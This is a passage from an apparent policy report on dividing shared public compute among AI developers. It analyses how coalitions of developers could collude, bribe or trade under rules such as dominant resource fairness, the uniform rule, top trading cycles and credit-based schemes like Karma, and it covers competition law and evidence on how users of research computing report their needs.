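Bribing another developer requires some knowledge of how much it values the facility. Suppose A offers 10 to C if C values the facility at less than 30 but agrees to report 30. If C's true value is 35, C would have joined anyway, but it can claim a value of 25 and collect the 10, so A risks paying for nothing.

Schummer discusses a 1996 result by Crémer on choices between two outcomes. Some Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms withstand any pair whose members don't know each other's values and can collude only through a side agreement that gives both a reason to be truthful. Groups of three can still manipulate every such mechanism, although two of the three can then cheat the third.

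Ignorance of rivals' values protects auctions less well. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* studies bidders that pay a rival to stay away and concludes that no efficient and strategyproof auction resists this simple form of collusion, even when bidders don't know each other's values. The agreement is fairly easy to enforce because a bidder can often see whether its rival took part. Transaction costs offer little protection either, because Schummer's results hold as long as some fixed fraction of each bribe, however small, reaches the recipient.

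### Lending and swapping compute

Developers can compensate each other without money if they can pass on what they receive. In the pool of 100 units, A, B and C can use 20, 50 and 70, and the uniform rule gives them 20, 40 and 40. If A instead claims it can use 50, each gets 33.3. A keeps the 20 it needs and lends the other 13.3 to B, so B has 46.7 and C has only 33.3. A has lost nothing, and B can return the favour later. The uniform rule therefore meets the strong standard only if developers can't lend.

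The uniform rule still prevents a coalition from lying and lending so that every member ends up with more useful compute. A member that already had all it needed can't gain, so every member would have to be a developer that received only the ceiling. To get more in total, the coalition would have to leave less for outsiders, which requires a lower ceiling, but then every member would also receive less.

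Dominant resource fairness (DRF) doesn't keep even this much. As an invented example, suppose A needs processors and memory in the normalised proportions $(1, 1/5)$, B needs $(1/5, 1)$, and C needs $(1, 1)$. If A and B both claim $(1, 1)$, the operator gives each developer a third of everything. A then gives B 2/9 of the total memory in exchange for 2/9 of the total processors.

| | A's usable share | B's usable share | C's usable share |
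|---|---|---|---|
| All are truthful | 5/11 | 5/11 | 5/11 |
| A and B lie, without trading | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A and B lie, then trade | 5/9 | 5/9 | 1/3 |

Every developer needs some of both resources, so DRF meets the strong standard here as long as nobody trades. With trade, A and B each gain about 0.10 and C loses about 0.12.

Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, calls a rule *reallocation-proof* if no group can misreport and then exchange money or units among its members to get a higher total payoff than it would by reporting truthfully and not trading. The paper considers an operator that buys identical units from several suppliers, where each extra unit costs a supplier more to produce than the last. The only reallocation-proof rule is to offer all suppliers the same fixed price per unit and let each sell as much as it likes, with or without fixed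 one-off payments on top. A similar result holds for an operator that sells units to buyers who value each extra unit less than the last.

Bribes are impossible because no supplier can affect another's price. The price must also be the same for everyone, or suppliers could profit from the difference. If the operator paid 3 per GPU hour to supplier P and only 2 to supplier Q, P could offer an extra hour and pay Q 2.50 to provide it. UK subsidy rules could give buyers a similar opportunity, because they let some companies receive more compute than others for the same project costs. If companies could resell compute, a company with a generous limit might request more than it needed and sell the rest to a company with a stricter limit.

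At a fixed price, developers will rarely ask for exactly the 100 units in the pool. If they ask for more, the operator has to ration, and collusion becomes worthwhile again. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows that colluders can then win more items by overbidding, possibly at the expense of everyone else. Suppose the operator holds a ballot for one block at a price of 50, and only A and B, who value it at 100 and 90, would pay that much. Each has a one-in-two chance of winning. If C also enters and promises to resell the block to A for 50, A's chance of getting it rises to two-thirds and B's falls to one-third.

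Trade after the allocation can be harmless. Under an equal split, a developer that can use only 20 of its 33.3 units could lend the rest without making anyone worse off. This technically violates reallocation-proofness, but Hagen acknowledges that an operator needn't prevent such trades if they improve efficiency without making the operator worse off. Trade becomes a problem when developers' reports determine how much they have available to trade. An operator should therefore restrict transfers if it bases allocations on reported needs, but has good reason to allow them if it ignores reports.

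### Developers that gain from a rival's loss

A developer that cares about what its rivals receive can gain from lying without a coalition. In the DRF example with five developers, developer 1 falsely claims to need storage and cuts developer 3's share from 1/2 to 1/3 without losing anything itself. The earlier discussion treated this lie as a favour to developer 2, but if developers 1 and 3 compete, it benefits developer 1 directly, and DRF is then not strategyproof.

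The uniform rule has the same weakness. Chandramouli and Sethuraman call this power over others' shares undesirable in the egalitarian mechanism and leave open whether a rule without it could be equally attractive.

The sharing incentive limits the damage under both rules because it protects a truthful developer no matter what the others report. Developer 3 still has more than a fifth of its dominant resource after the attack.

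Under DRF, sabotage also hurts the saboteur when every developer needs some of every resource. A developer can reduce the common share by claiming to need more of a scarce resource, but its own share falls by as much as each rival's. With one rival, this is worthwhile only if the developer values the rival's loss more than it minds its own, but with four rivals, it is worthwhile if the developer values each rival's loss more than a quarter as much as it minds its own.

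Posted prices stop working too, because one developer's purchase now affects another. Suppose A gains 20 from buying access at a posted price, and B loses 25 if A has it. B can pay A 22 to refuse. A fixed charge can solve this problem if the harm is known. In Schummer's example, an office worker's air conditioner causes a neighbour a known loss of 1 whenever it is on. The worker must pay the neighbour exactly 1 to use it, so the neighbour is indifferent and has no reason to offer a bribe. An operator could similarly charge A 25 and pass the money to B, but only if it knew that the harm was 25, and B would have a reason to exaggerate it.

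Economists call such effects *allocative externalities*. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, explain that a bidder facing them can't value winning without predicting who would win otherwise. In their example, three firms bid for an innovation, and the same second-price auction can have different outcomes depending on what the firms expect. Winning in itself is worth 50 to each firm. Firms 1 and 2 each lose 40 if the other wins and 10 if firm 3 wins, while firm 3 loses 30 if either of the others wins. If firms 1 and 2 each expect the other to win, they bid up to 90, and one of them wins at that price. If they both expect their competitor to be firm 3, they bid only 60. Firm 3 is willing to pay 80, so it wins and pays 60.

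The operator can restore truthful bidding by individual developers with a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each developer reports how much it values every possible allocation, including those that benefit only its rivals. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that this remains efficient as long as each developer knows its own gains and losses. But coalitions can manipulate such mechanisms, and developers would have to tell the operator how much each competitor's gains would hurt them.

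### Why rivals may refuse to help each other

Rivalry also makes some coalitions less likely. In the second-price auction, B could save A 50 by bidding zero, and lost nothing if it didn't care about A. If B competes with A, it would rather raise its bid to 99 and make A pay 9 more, though it would risk winning at a loss if it had overestimated A's value.

A side payment can overcome this reluctance if the rivalry isn't too strong. Suppose each developer counts a gain of 1 to the other as a loss of $s$ to itself, and A pays B an amount $t$ out of the 50 it saves. Both benefit if

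$$50 - t > s\,t \quad \text{and} \quad t > s\,(50 - t).$$

Some payment satisfies both conditions whenever $s$ is less than 1. With $s = 1/2$, any payment between 16.7 and 33.3 works. If $s = 1$, meaning that hurting the rival matters as much as helping oneself, no payment gives both developers a reason to agree.

Research on auctions suggests that rivalry tends to weaken coalitions without eliminating them. Caillaud and Jehiel (1998), in *Collusion in Auctions with Externalities*, find that collusion can be imperfect when a buyer would rather the good go unsold than go to a rival. Biran, in *Strategic Collusion in Auctions with Externalities*, studies bidders who negotiate before a first-price auction. If losing bidders don't care who wins, all the bidders join one ring and get the good for a minimal price, but if they do care, only small rings may form.

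Rivals can also rely on each other to block a newcomer. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe two established firms that have no use for a licence but would each lose more from a newcomer's entry than the licence is worth to the newcomer. Either would pay to keep the newcomer out, but each would prefer the other to pay, so one may stay away from the auction to make the other act. If there are two licences, they can buy one each and share the cost of keeping the newcomer out. An operator that splits its compute into more blocks could therefore make such collusion easier.

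A coalition that tries to keep machines idle may be the most worrying kind for an operator that wants them used. *Collusion in the Presence of Externalities* (Rhee, 2007) shows that as externalities grow, a cartel cares more about keeping the probability of a sale low than about paying the seller less.

### Shared investors and competition law

Several leading developers had financial ties to their rivals going into 2026. Microsoft, which trains its own models, announced in October 2025 that it held about 27 per cent of OpenAI and that OpenAI had committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services. In November, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Google and Amazon, which also develop models, had both invested billions in Anthropic and supplied it with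 compute. Amazon had also signed a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI.

These ties make side payments easier to arrange and harder to recognise, because a discount on cloud services or an earlier delivery date looks like ordinary business. They also give investors a reason to encourage favours. In the second-price example, an investor with 27 per cent of A would gain 13.5 if B bid zero, and would lose nothing on a stake in B, because B would have been outbid anyway. But a minority investor may not be able to tell either company what to bid, and none of this shows that the companies coordinate their requests.

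Competition law forbids much of this. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and prosecutors can treat bid rigging as a crime. Article 101 of the EU treaty and the UK's Competition Act prohibit agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, which can include exchanging confidential plans with a competitor. It is less clear how these laws would apply to developers that jointly exaggerate their requests for free public compute, since there is no price to rig. Joint applications can also be legitimate, for example when two companies run a research project together.

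Hagen suggests that competition authorities can detect side deals in money or physical units fairly easily, which would leave colluders able to do little more than coordinate their reports. Shinozaki, citing the auction economist Paul Klemperer, notes that much collusive bidding is hard to challenge in court. An operator that relies on the law to deter bribes may therefore still need the strong standard to deter free favours.

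Operators and legislators can add more specific rules. In 1975, the US Congress banned joint bids for offshore oil leases by two or more of the eight largest private oil companies. In 1997, the Federal Communications Commission fined the telecoms company Mercury PCS $650,000 for using the last digits of its bids to signal its strategy to other bidders. For compute, an operator could ban transfers and require applicants to disclose investments and supply contracts with one another. It should also treat companies with the same owner as one applicant, because competition law generally doesn't stop a parent company from coordinating with a wholly owned subsidiary.

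## What to settle for when no rule meets the standard

Sometimes every rule that an operator could accept fails even the weak standard. The operator can then choose a rule that limits how much a coalition gains, or one that prevents only the lies a coalition could recognise as profitable with little information. What developers know matters even for rules that meet the full standard, because a coalition that is unsure about outsiders may gain on average from a lie that would hurt one member or another in every case.

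### Limiting the gain

Dominant resource fairness withstands coalitions partly because developers need resources in fixed proportions. But many developers can replace time on one cluster with time on another, so an allocation is worth the sum of its parts. Truthfulness is then hard to combine with fairness. Splitting every cluster equally achieves both, but gives developers time on machines they can't use.

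Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, accept that coalitions will gain and measure by how much. Let $m_i$ be the value that member $i$ gets from a joint lie, divided by the value it would get if the whole coalition were truthful. For coalitions $S$ of at most $c$ members, the *group incentive ratio* (GIR) and its strong version (SGIR) are

$$\text{GIR}(c) = \sup\, \min_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad \text{SGIR}(c) = \sup\, \Big\{ \max_{i \in S} m_i \;:\; m_j \ge 1 \text{ for all } j \in S \Big\},$$

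where "sup" means the limit over all coalitions, true values, lies and outsiders' reports. The ordinary ratio follows the member that gains least, and the strong ratio follows the member that gains most while no partner loses. If the ratio is 1 for coalitions of every size, the rule meets the weak or the strong standard respectively.

Huang and colleagues calculate both ratios for three well-known rules:

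- *Maximum Nash welfare* divides the goods so that the product of everyone's reported values is as large as possible. This gives the same result as handing everyone equal amounts of artificial money and setting prices at which they buy up all the goods.
- *Probabilistic serial*, the equal-speed lottery for assigning slots, can also divide goods. Participants then draw shares of their favourite remaining good instead of chances.
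- *Round-robin* is for goods that can't be divided. Participants take turns in a fixed order, each picking its favourite remaining good, until nothing is left.

| Rule | Fairness under truthful reports | Ratio for one liar | Ordinary ratio, $c$ members | Strong ratio, $c$ members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash welfare | Envy-free | 2 | 2 | $c+1$ |
| Probabilistic serial | Envy-free | 2 | $c+1$ | $c+1$ |
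| Round-robin | Envy-free up to one good | 2 | $c+1$ | Unlimited if $c \ge 2$ |

(*Envy-free up to one good* means that any envy would disappear if the envied participant gave up one of its goods.)

Two developers can manipulate maximum Nash welfare by lying together. Suppose ten developers share ten equal clusters. A and B can use all of them, while the other eight can use only clusters 3 to 10. A and B falsely claim that they can't use clusters 1 and 2 either.

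| Reports | A's value | B's value | Value for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are truthful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A lies | 0.89 | 2 | 0.89 |
| A and B lie and share clusters 1 and 2 equally | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| A and B lie, and A gets 90 per cent of clusters 1 and 2 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.8 |

When both lie, all ten developers appear to need the same eight clusters, so the rule gives each developer 0.8. Nobody claims clusters 1 and 2, so the rule may give them to anyone, but A and B can secure them by reporting a tiny value for them instead of none. With more developers and clusters, the gains approach the limits in the first table, which are 2 for both members or 3 for one of them.

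These limits follow from the artificial prices. If each member's truthful value and budget are both scaled to 1, no member can get more than 1 unit of value per unit of money at the truthful prices. The value of what the coalition gets by lying is therefore at most what it would cost at those prices. Outsiders spend at least as much as before on the goods that become cheaper after the lie, so the coalition gets no more of these goods than it had, and they are worth at most its old budget of $c$. The coalition buys the remaining goods with its new budget at prices no lower than before, so they also cost at most $c$ at the old prices. The total is therefore at most $2c$. If the members share it equally, each at most doubles its value. If all but one stay at 1, the last gets at most $c+1$.

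Neither ratio measures the harm to outsiders, who lose a fifth of their value in the example. But envy-freeness partly protects them, because it guarantees a truthful developer at least what an equal split of every cluster would give it, whatever the others report. Here that minimum is exactly 0.8.

Under probabilistic serial, both members of a pair can almost triple their value. With ten developers, a construction by Huang and colleagues raises one member's value from 10 to 28 and the other's from 100 to 260. Both members first compete for the goods that outsiders want, then collect the goods that nobody else was going to take. The first member wants so few of these that the second loses little value.

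The unlimited ratio for round-robin looks worse than it is. Take three developers that pick testing slots in the order A, B, C, with A also picking the last slot. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is from Huang and colleagues.)

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Value to B | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Value to C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

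If all are truthful, A takes slot 1, B slot 2 and C slot 3, and A is left with slot 4. If A instead takes slot 3 first, B takes slot 1 and C has to settle for slot 4, which leaves slot 2 for A's second turn. A's value rises from 12 to 21, and B's rises from 10 to 1,000. The more B values slot 1, the higher the ratio. But B doesn't lie, and A would have done this even without colluding with B. The ratio mostly reflects B's good luck, although B would have reason to pay A if A hesitated.

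Huang and colleagues consider a ratio of 2 reasonably safe because finding the best lie takes heavy computation and full knowledge of the other reports. That is less reassuring for a handful of frontier developers, which have the computing power and may know a good deal about one another. Twice the compute could also make an otherwise impossible training run possible.

### Ruling out only obvious lies

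The second relaxation disregards lies that a coalition could identify only by knowing the outsiders' reports. For each joint report, consider all the outcomes that could follow, depending on what outsiders do. A lie is an *obvious group manipulation* in either of two cases:

- Truthful reporting could lead to an outcome that every member likes less than anything the lie could lead to.
- The lie could lead to an outcome that every member likes more than anything truthful reporting could lead to.

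Arribillaga and colleagues use this definition for votes. In *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026) independently developed a version for exchanging items, in which one member must gain and none may lose.

For developers that hold one slot each, the relaxation gives the operator no new rules to choose from. If the relaxed test considers only developers that lie alone, it excludes almost nothing. A truthful developer might have to keep its own slot, because all the other owners might want to keep theirs, and no lie can remove that possibility. It might also get its favourite slot, because that slot's owner might want to swap. So any rule passes if it never leaves a developer worse off than with its own slot and never misses a swap that two developers would both welcome. But Doi and colleagues prove that once the test covers groups, top trading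 cycles is the only such rule that passes, and it already meets the strong standard.

Demoor, Jané-Ballarín and colleagues (2026), in *Non-obvious Manipulability with Groups in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, find more room with a different test. Developers lie individually, but each knows the preferences of its own group and nothing about outsiders. In their example, with months in place of houses, A and B form a group and C is an outsider:

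| Developer | Holds | Ranking of months, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A | March | May, April, March |
| B | April | May, March, April |
| C | May | April, March, May |

Under ordinary top trading cycles, B and C swap and A keeps March, its last choice. A could have had April by trading with B alone, so it has reason to want their group to stay out of the wider exchange. Demoor and colleagues run the trades in stages, first within each group and then among everyone. Here, A and B swap first, and then A trades April to C for May. Nobody does worse than it would by trading only within its own group. The motivation comes from kidney exchange, where hospitals have withheld their easily matched patients from shared programmes.

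The staged rule is efficient and passes the new test, but it isn't strategyproof. B ends up with March, but if it had claimed to prefer April to March, it would have skipped the first swap and traded April to C for May. This false claim is risky unless B knows that C wants April, because B could otherwise be stuck with its last choice.

For votes among three or more options, the relaxation helps only in special cases. Arribillaga and colleagues show that, among rules that consider only each voter's favourite, only dictatorships leave no group with an obvious lie. Majority rules fail too. Suppose A ranks three tests 1, 2, 3; B ranks them 2, 3, 1; and C ranks them 3, 1, 2. The operator runs any test that most of them rank first. If it resolves this three-way split by choosing test 1, B and C, who both prefer test 3 to test 1, can guarantee test 3 by ranking it first. Whichever test the operator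 chooses, two of the three have a lie of this kind.

The one exception is the case of four voters and three options. In that case, no group has an obvious lie under the *Borda count*, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The rule is efficient and treats all voters alike, but a well-informed developer can still manipulate it. Suppose developers B and C rank the tests 2, 1, 3, D ranks them 3, 1, 2, and A ranks them 1, 2, 3. Tests 1 and 2 tie on five points, and test 2 wins because the operator breaks ties in its favour. If A moves test 2 to last place, test 1 wins.

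An operator that worries only about smaller coalitions can instead designate one developer to choose the test unless all the others agree on a different one. With five developers, no coalition of three or fewer has an obvious lie, but the four developers other than the designated one do. The drawback is that the designated developer usually gets its way.

### Coalitions that are unsure about outsiders

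Under a strategyproof rule, a single developer does best by reporting truthfully whatever the others report, so truthful reporting is also best on average. *Robust group strategy-proofness* (Kivinen and Tumennasan, 2021) shows that this reasoning fails for coalitions.

In their example, A, B and C each own one slot and use top trading cycles. A and B both value C's slot at 10, each other's at 6 and their own at 1. They don't know whether C prefers A's slot or B's, and consider both equally likely. (C values its favourite at 10 and its own slot at 1.)

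| C's favourite | Values for A, B, C if all are truthful | Values for A, B, C if A and B lie |
|---|---|---|
| A's slot | 10, 1, 10 | 6, 6, 1 |
| B's slot | 1, 10, 10 | 6, 6, 1 |
| Average | 5.5, 5.5, 10 | 6, 6, 1 |

If all three report truthfully, C trades with either A or B, and the other keeps its own slot. If A and B instead claim to want each other's slots most, they swap and C keeps its own. The strong standard holds because the lie always makes either A or B worse off. But neither knows in advance which one, so each may accept a possible loss in return for protection against a larger one, without any payment between them.

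The agreement depends on trust. If A breaks its promise and B keeps it, A gets C's slot whichever slot C prefers, while B's average falls to 3.5.

It also depends on what A and B believe about C's preference. If they valued each other's slots at only 4 and agreed about which slot C was likely to want, they couldn't both expect to gain, because their expected values under truthful reports would still add up to 11. But if A feared that C wanted B's slot while B feared that C wanted A's, each would expect to be left with its own slot, and both would accept the other's slot at a value of 4.

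Kivinen and Tumennasan therefore propose *robust group strategy-proofness*, which requires that no coalition be able to justify a lie. A coalition can justify a lie only if every member has some belief about the others' preferences under which it expects to be strictly better off. Each member must also believe that its partners have reason to join, given beliefs of their own that meet the same conditions.

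A fixed queue meets this standard. The developer at the front never has a reason to join a coalition, so the next one can't count on its help, and the same reasoning applies to each developer after that. Deferred acceptance meets the standard only if the priority order is nearly the same for every slot. With one place per slot, the same two developers must hold the top two positions for every slot, in either order, and each developer below them must have the same position for every slot. For top trading cycles, this condition is necessary but not always sufficient. Top trading cycles therefore fails whenever three or more developers own one slot each, because each owner has first priority for its own slot.

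The uniform rule fails if developers have to accept the whole pool even when it exceeds their needs, because a lie can then help one member when there is too much and another when there is too little. Kivinen and Tumennasan fix this by having one participant absorb any surplus and applying the uniform rule to the rest. A compute pool can achieve the same effect by leaving the surplus idle.

The rule is then safe because a member can gain only if the lie raises the ceiling and some partner makes room by reporting less than the old ceiling. The member that gains must have reported more than the old ceiling. The member with the smallest report therefore never gains, whatever the outsiders need, and has no reason to join.

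The same kind of reasoning applies to a rule for choosing the size of a shared facility. The developers split the cost equally, and the operator builds the smallest size anyone asks for. Kivinen and Tumennasan prove that this rule meets the robust standard if the possible sizes come in whole steps, such as numbers of testing rooms. If any size is possible, the proof fails, because each member can believe that a partner wants a slightly smaller facility than it wants itself.

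### Fitting the rule to what developers know

Incentive ratios suit an operator that expects well-informed coalitions, because they assume that members know everything. Under maximum Nash welfare, at least one member of any coalition can at most double its value, so the operator doesn't need to predict how large coalitions will be. If members can compensate one another, the relevant measure is the strong ratio, which grows with the size of the coalition. Probabilistic serial has the same strong ratio, but its limit applies to every member even when partners lose. It therefore also covers coalitions that sacrifice one developer to benefit another and coalitions that are unsure about outsiders.

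The test for obvious lies makes sense when developers know the rule but can't predict each other's reports. That might describe hundreds of startups applying for cloud credits, but it doesn't describe a few frontier developers that share investors and suppliers very well. An operator that used the test with them would be relying on them not to find out what the others will report.

An operator can influence what developers know, but the effect depends on the rule. If the operator uses top trading cycles and announces which slots are in demand, A and B learn which of them C will trade with, and that developer no longer wants insurance. Under the staged version, B learns from the same announcement that C wants April, which is all B needs to know to lie safely. With a fixed queue or the uniform rule, no coalition has a lie from which all its members expect to gain, whether the operator publishes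 the requests or keeps them secret.

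## Running the rule over many rounds

Developers' needs change, so an operator will usually divide its compute again every month or quarter. Each time, it can ignore past allocations or give priority to developers that have received less. Ignoring past allocations lets coalitions exchange favours between rounds. If the operator takes them into account, even one developer may gain by lying.

### Favours exchanged between rounds

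If the operator applies the uniform rule separately in each round, and a usable unit of compute is worth the same to a developer in every round, the strong standard still holds. As in a single round, a coalition can't increase the total compute that its members can use in any round. Its total over all rounds can't rise either, so one member can gain only if another loses.

This guarantee fails if compute is more urgent in some rounds than in others. In an invented example, A, B and C share 90 units in each of two rounds, and each could use all 90. A unit is worth 1 to A in the first round and 3 in the second, and worth 3 to B in the first round and 1 in the second. If all are truthful, each gets 30 units a round, worth a total of 120 to A and 120 to B. If A asks for nothing in the first round and B asks for nothing in the second, each gets 45 units when it needs them most, worth 135. Both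 gain, so the repeated rule fails even the weak standard. C gains too, because asking for less under the uniform rule raises the ceiling for everyone, so the operator may have no reason to object.

Once B has received its 45 units, it would do better to break its promise and take 30 units in the second round, which are worth 30 to it. But if the same pattern of needs recurs, B then loses the 15 it would have gained from each later exchange. Repetition can therefore sustain a coalition that would break up in a single round.

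### When past use counts

Applying the rule afresh each round can produce very uneven totals. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example with three participants that each contribute one unit a round for three rounds. Two of them can use two units in every round. The third needs nothing until the last round, when it can use six. All three need the same amount in total, but the first two receive 4 units each and the third receives 1.

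*Dynamic max-min fairness* corrects this by evening out the participants' running totals as far as possible without taking back earlier allocations. But a developer can raise its share in a later round by asking for less in an earlier one. Suppose A and B share 100 units in each of two rounds, and each could use all of them. If both are truthful, each gets 50 units per round. If A claims to need nothing in the first round, B gets all 100 units, and A gets all 100 in the second. A's total is the same, but a developer with a large training run may much prefer 100 units at once to 50 units twice.

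With a third round, a lie can also increase the total. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) gives an example from earlier work in which three users share 8 units a round. A can use all 8 in every round, B in the first and third, and C only in the second.

| Developer | Units per round if A is truthful | Total | Units per round if A hides its first need | Total |
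|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 3 | 9 | 0, 4, 6 | 10 |
| B | 4, 0, 5 | 9 | 8, 0, 2 | 10 |
| C | 0, 6, 0 | 6 | 0, 4, 0 | 4 |

By lying, A gives up 4 units in the first round. It then starts the second round level with C, so it gets 2 more units in that round than it otherwise would, at C's expense. In the third round, the rule evens out the totals of A and B, and A recovers part of what it gave up. A and B both gain, although B has told the truth throughout. To gain, A must predict the others' needs correctly. If the third round doesn't happen, the lie leaves A with 4 units instead of 6.

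Fikioris and colleagues prove that a single liar can increase its total by at most half, and they construct a case where the gain approaches 41 per cent. Over-reporting never helps. To see why the limit is half, let $R$ be the total that the liar, A, would receive by being truthful. By under-reporting, A frees at most $R$ units for others, so the developers that end up ahead of what they would have received if A had been truthful are ahead by at most $R$ in total. A can move further ahead in a round only if another developer gets less in that round than it would have if A had been truthful. The rule cuts another developer's share in this way only if that developer is at least as far ahead as A. Together the two are ahead by at most $R$, so A is ahead by at most $R/2$.

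Similar reasoning shows that a coalition can at most double the combined total its members would have received by being truthful. One member could still more than double its own total. For example, if two members would have received equal totals by being truthful, this limit would allow one to triple its total while the other breaks even.

The gains can be much larger when developers use resources at different rates. Suppose A and B share 100 GPU hours a round, and the rule evens out the total number of experiments each has run. The figures are invented, but the example follows a simplified one by Fikioris and colleagues. In the first round, each experiment takes A 4 GPU hours and B only 1. In the second round, the rates reverse. If both report their needs truthfully, they run 20 experiments each in both rounds. If A claims to need nothing in the first round, B runs 100 experiments, and A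 then runs 100 in the second. Each ends up with 100 experiments instead of 40.

If dominant resource fairness (DRF) accounts for past use in this way, a single liar can multiply its total by at most $1+\rho$. Here $\rho$ is the largest ratio, for any resource in any round, between the liar's need per unit of work and another developer's. In the example, $\rho$ is 4, so the limit is 5, and other figures can bring the gain arbitrarily close to the limit. The limit applies only if every developer needs some of every resource. Otherwise, over-reporting can also benefit a liar, and the possible gain grows with the number of resources.

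### Declaring every need in advance

An operator can prevent these lies by collecting the reports for all rounds at the start. In *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds*, Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2022) study a rule that makes the smallest total as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. They prove that this rule meets the strong standard and is envy-free and efficient. In the three-round example, A, B and C would get 8 units each. If A hid its first need, B would get the whole first round, C the second and A the third, so A would still get 8.

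However, some developers may do worse under this rule than if they had kept their own machines. Suppose ten developers each contribute 10 units a round to a pool of 100. In the first round, each has work for 20 units. In the second, only A needs compute, and it needs 10 units. On its own, A would have had 10 units in each round, or 20 in total. The rule gives each developer 11 units over the two rounds, so A gets 10 in the second but only 1 in the first.

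Li and colleagues prove that each participant gets at least half of what it would have had alone, and that no rule that maximises the smallest total can guarantee more. An operator can't fix this shortfall by requiring the full sharing incentive, because maximising the smallest total under that requirement is not strategyproof.

The guarantee also assumes that developers know their future needs. A developer whose release slips by six months will want to revise its report, but if the operator allows this, developers can again base their requests on earlier rounds. Binding reports make more sense for needs that follow a regular cycle than for frontier training runs.

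### Developers that join later

*No Agent Left Behind* (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2013) considers participants that arrive one at a time, stay, and need resources in fixed proportions. The operator knows how many will eventually come but can't take back anything it has allocated. It could hold most of the pool back for later arrivals, but efficiency requires it to make good use of the combined entitlements of those already present.

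Efficiency in this sense is incompatible with envy-freeness. Suppose three developers will share two resources, and the first two to arrive, A and B, need them in the proportions $(1, 1/9)$ and $(1/9, 1)$. Once both have arrived, efficiency requires the operator to hand out two-thirds of at least one resource, which means giving A or B at least 3/5 of its dominant resource. If A gets that much and C then arrives with the same needs as A, at most 2/5 of A's dominant resource is left, so C envies A.

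Kash and colleagues offer two rules that avoid the conflict. Their dynamic version of DRF allows C to envy A, but gives A nothing more while the envy lasts. In the example, A and B get 3/5 each and C gets 1/3. The other rule allocates less at first so that no developer will envy another, whatever later arrivals need. Both rules are strategyproof against a developer that lies about its needs without coordinating with others. But the model takes the order of arrival as given. Under the first rule, C would have done better to arrive before A, so real developers might apply before they know what they need.

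### Credits for lending

*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) proposes tracking past use with credits. In each round, every user is guaranteed a fixed fraction, $\alpha$, of its equal share. The rest goes into a common pool, along with any guaranteed units that users don't need. A user spends one credit for each unit it borrows from the pool and earns one whenever another user borrows a unit it donated. All users also receive some credits when they join, and more in each round for the part of their share that isn't guaranteed.

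Users' needs can vary a great deal over time. In records from Google and the database company Snowflake, Vuppalapati and colleagues found that the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average for 40 to 70 per cent of users. In tests on real workloads, Karma matched the average performance of starting afresh each round and reduced the disparity between users by a factor of up to about 2.4.

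Vuppalapati and colleagues report that Karma limits the gains from lying even when users collude. According to Zahedi and Freeman, the theoretical guarantees cover only the case $\alpha = 0$, in which Karma is the same as dynamic max-min fairness. In that case, a coalition can at most double its total, and A's lie in the three-round example still works.

Some users may also be better off not joining. Zahedi and Freeman simulated 50 participants over 500 rounds with demands from Google's records. Under Karma with $\alpha = 1/2$, about 36 per cent of participants got less than they would have had from their own machines, although the worst-off lost only about 4 per cent on average. Nobody lost under their own rule, LendRecoup, which gives lenders first claim on the units they are owed. In their example with three participants, the one that waits until the last round gets all 3 units in that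 round, and everyone ends up with 3 in total.

LendRecoup isn't strategyproof, and Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can give lenders this kind of priority and also be strategyproof, efficient and independent of participants' identities. In their proof, one of three participants hides a need for one unit in the first round. It gains half a unit in the second round, because it now has as many credits as its rival for the spare unit instead of fewer. It gains a whole unit in the fifth round, because its rival in that round is now in debt. Its total rises from 4 to 4.5 units, and another participant loses half a unit.

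Credits can also show how urgent a need is if participants bid with them. A and B, who exchanged favours because their urgent rounds differed, could then do so openly. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind of scheme on 400 people recruited online, who played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds. In each round, they met in random pairs, and each person learned privately how much winning would be worth. The higher bidder won and gave up the credits they had bid, which were shared equally among the group. About 90 per cent of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, and most of the others had stopped bidding actively. The most common mistake was to bid too much when winning was worth little.

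Coalitions had almost no chance to form in this experiment, because opponents were anonymous and any two people met fewer than three times on average. A handful of frontier developers would bid against each other constantly, so two of them could take turns bidding almost nothing when they met and save their credits for rounds against others.

### How users of research computing behave

Zachariadis and colleagues studied how users of real shared machines report their needs. Between February and June 2026, they interviewed staff at seven organisations, including computing facilities, UKRI and the government department responsible for public compute. They also surveyed ten people, six who ran or supported computing systems and four who worked for funders or other institutions. The interviews and the survey both suggest that users routinely ask for more running time than they need. The survey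 respondents mostly described other people's behaviour, and ten people are too few to show how common the practice is.

Operators also distinguished between capacity that jobs have reserved and capacity that is doing useful work. A machine can be fully reserved while much of it sits idle. Facilities almost always charge projects for what they reserve, which does little to discourage padding. No one knows how large the gap is across the UK, because facilities don't record it consistently.

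The study includes a model of strategic reporting. A user who reports a short running time risks having the job stopped before it finishes, while one who reports a long time waits longer in the queue and may face a penalty. Zachariadis and colleagues ran a related experiment on 7,000 synthetic jobs but did not simulate these choices. They modelled the jobs on records from Anvil, an American university supercomputer, because they couldn't obtain British records on workable terms.

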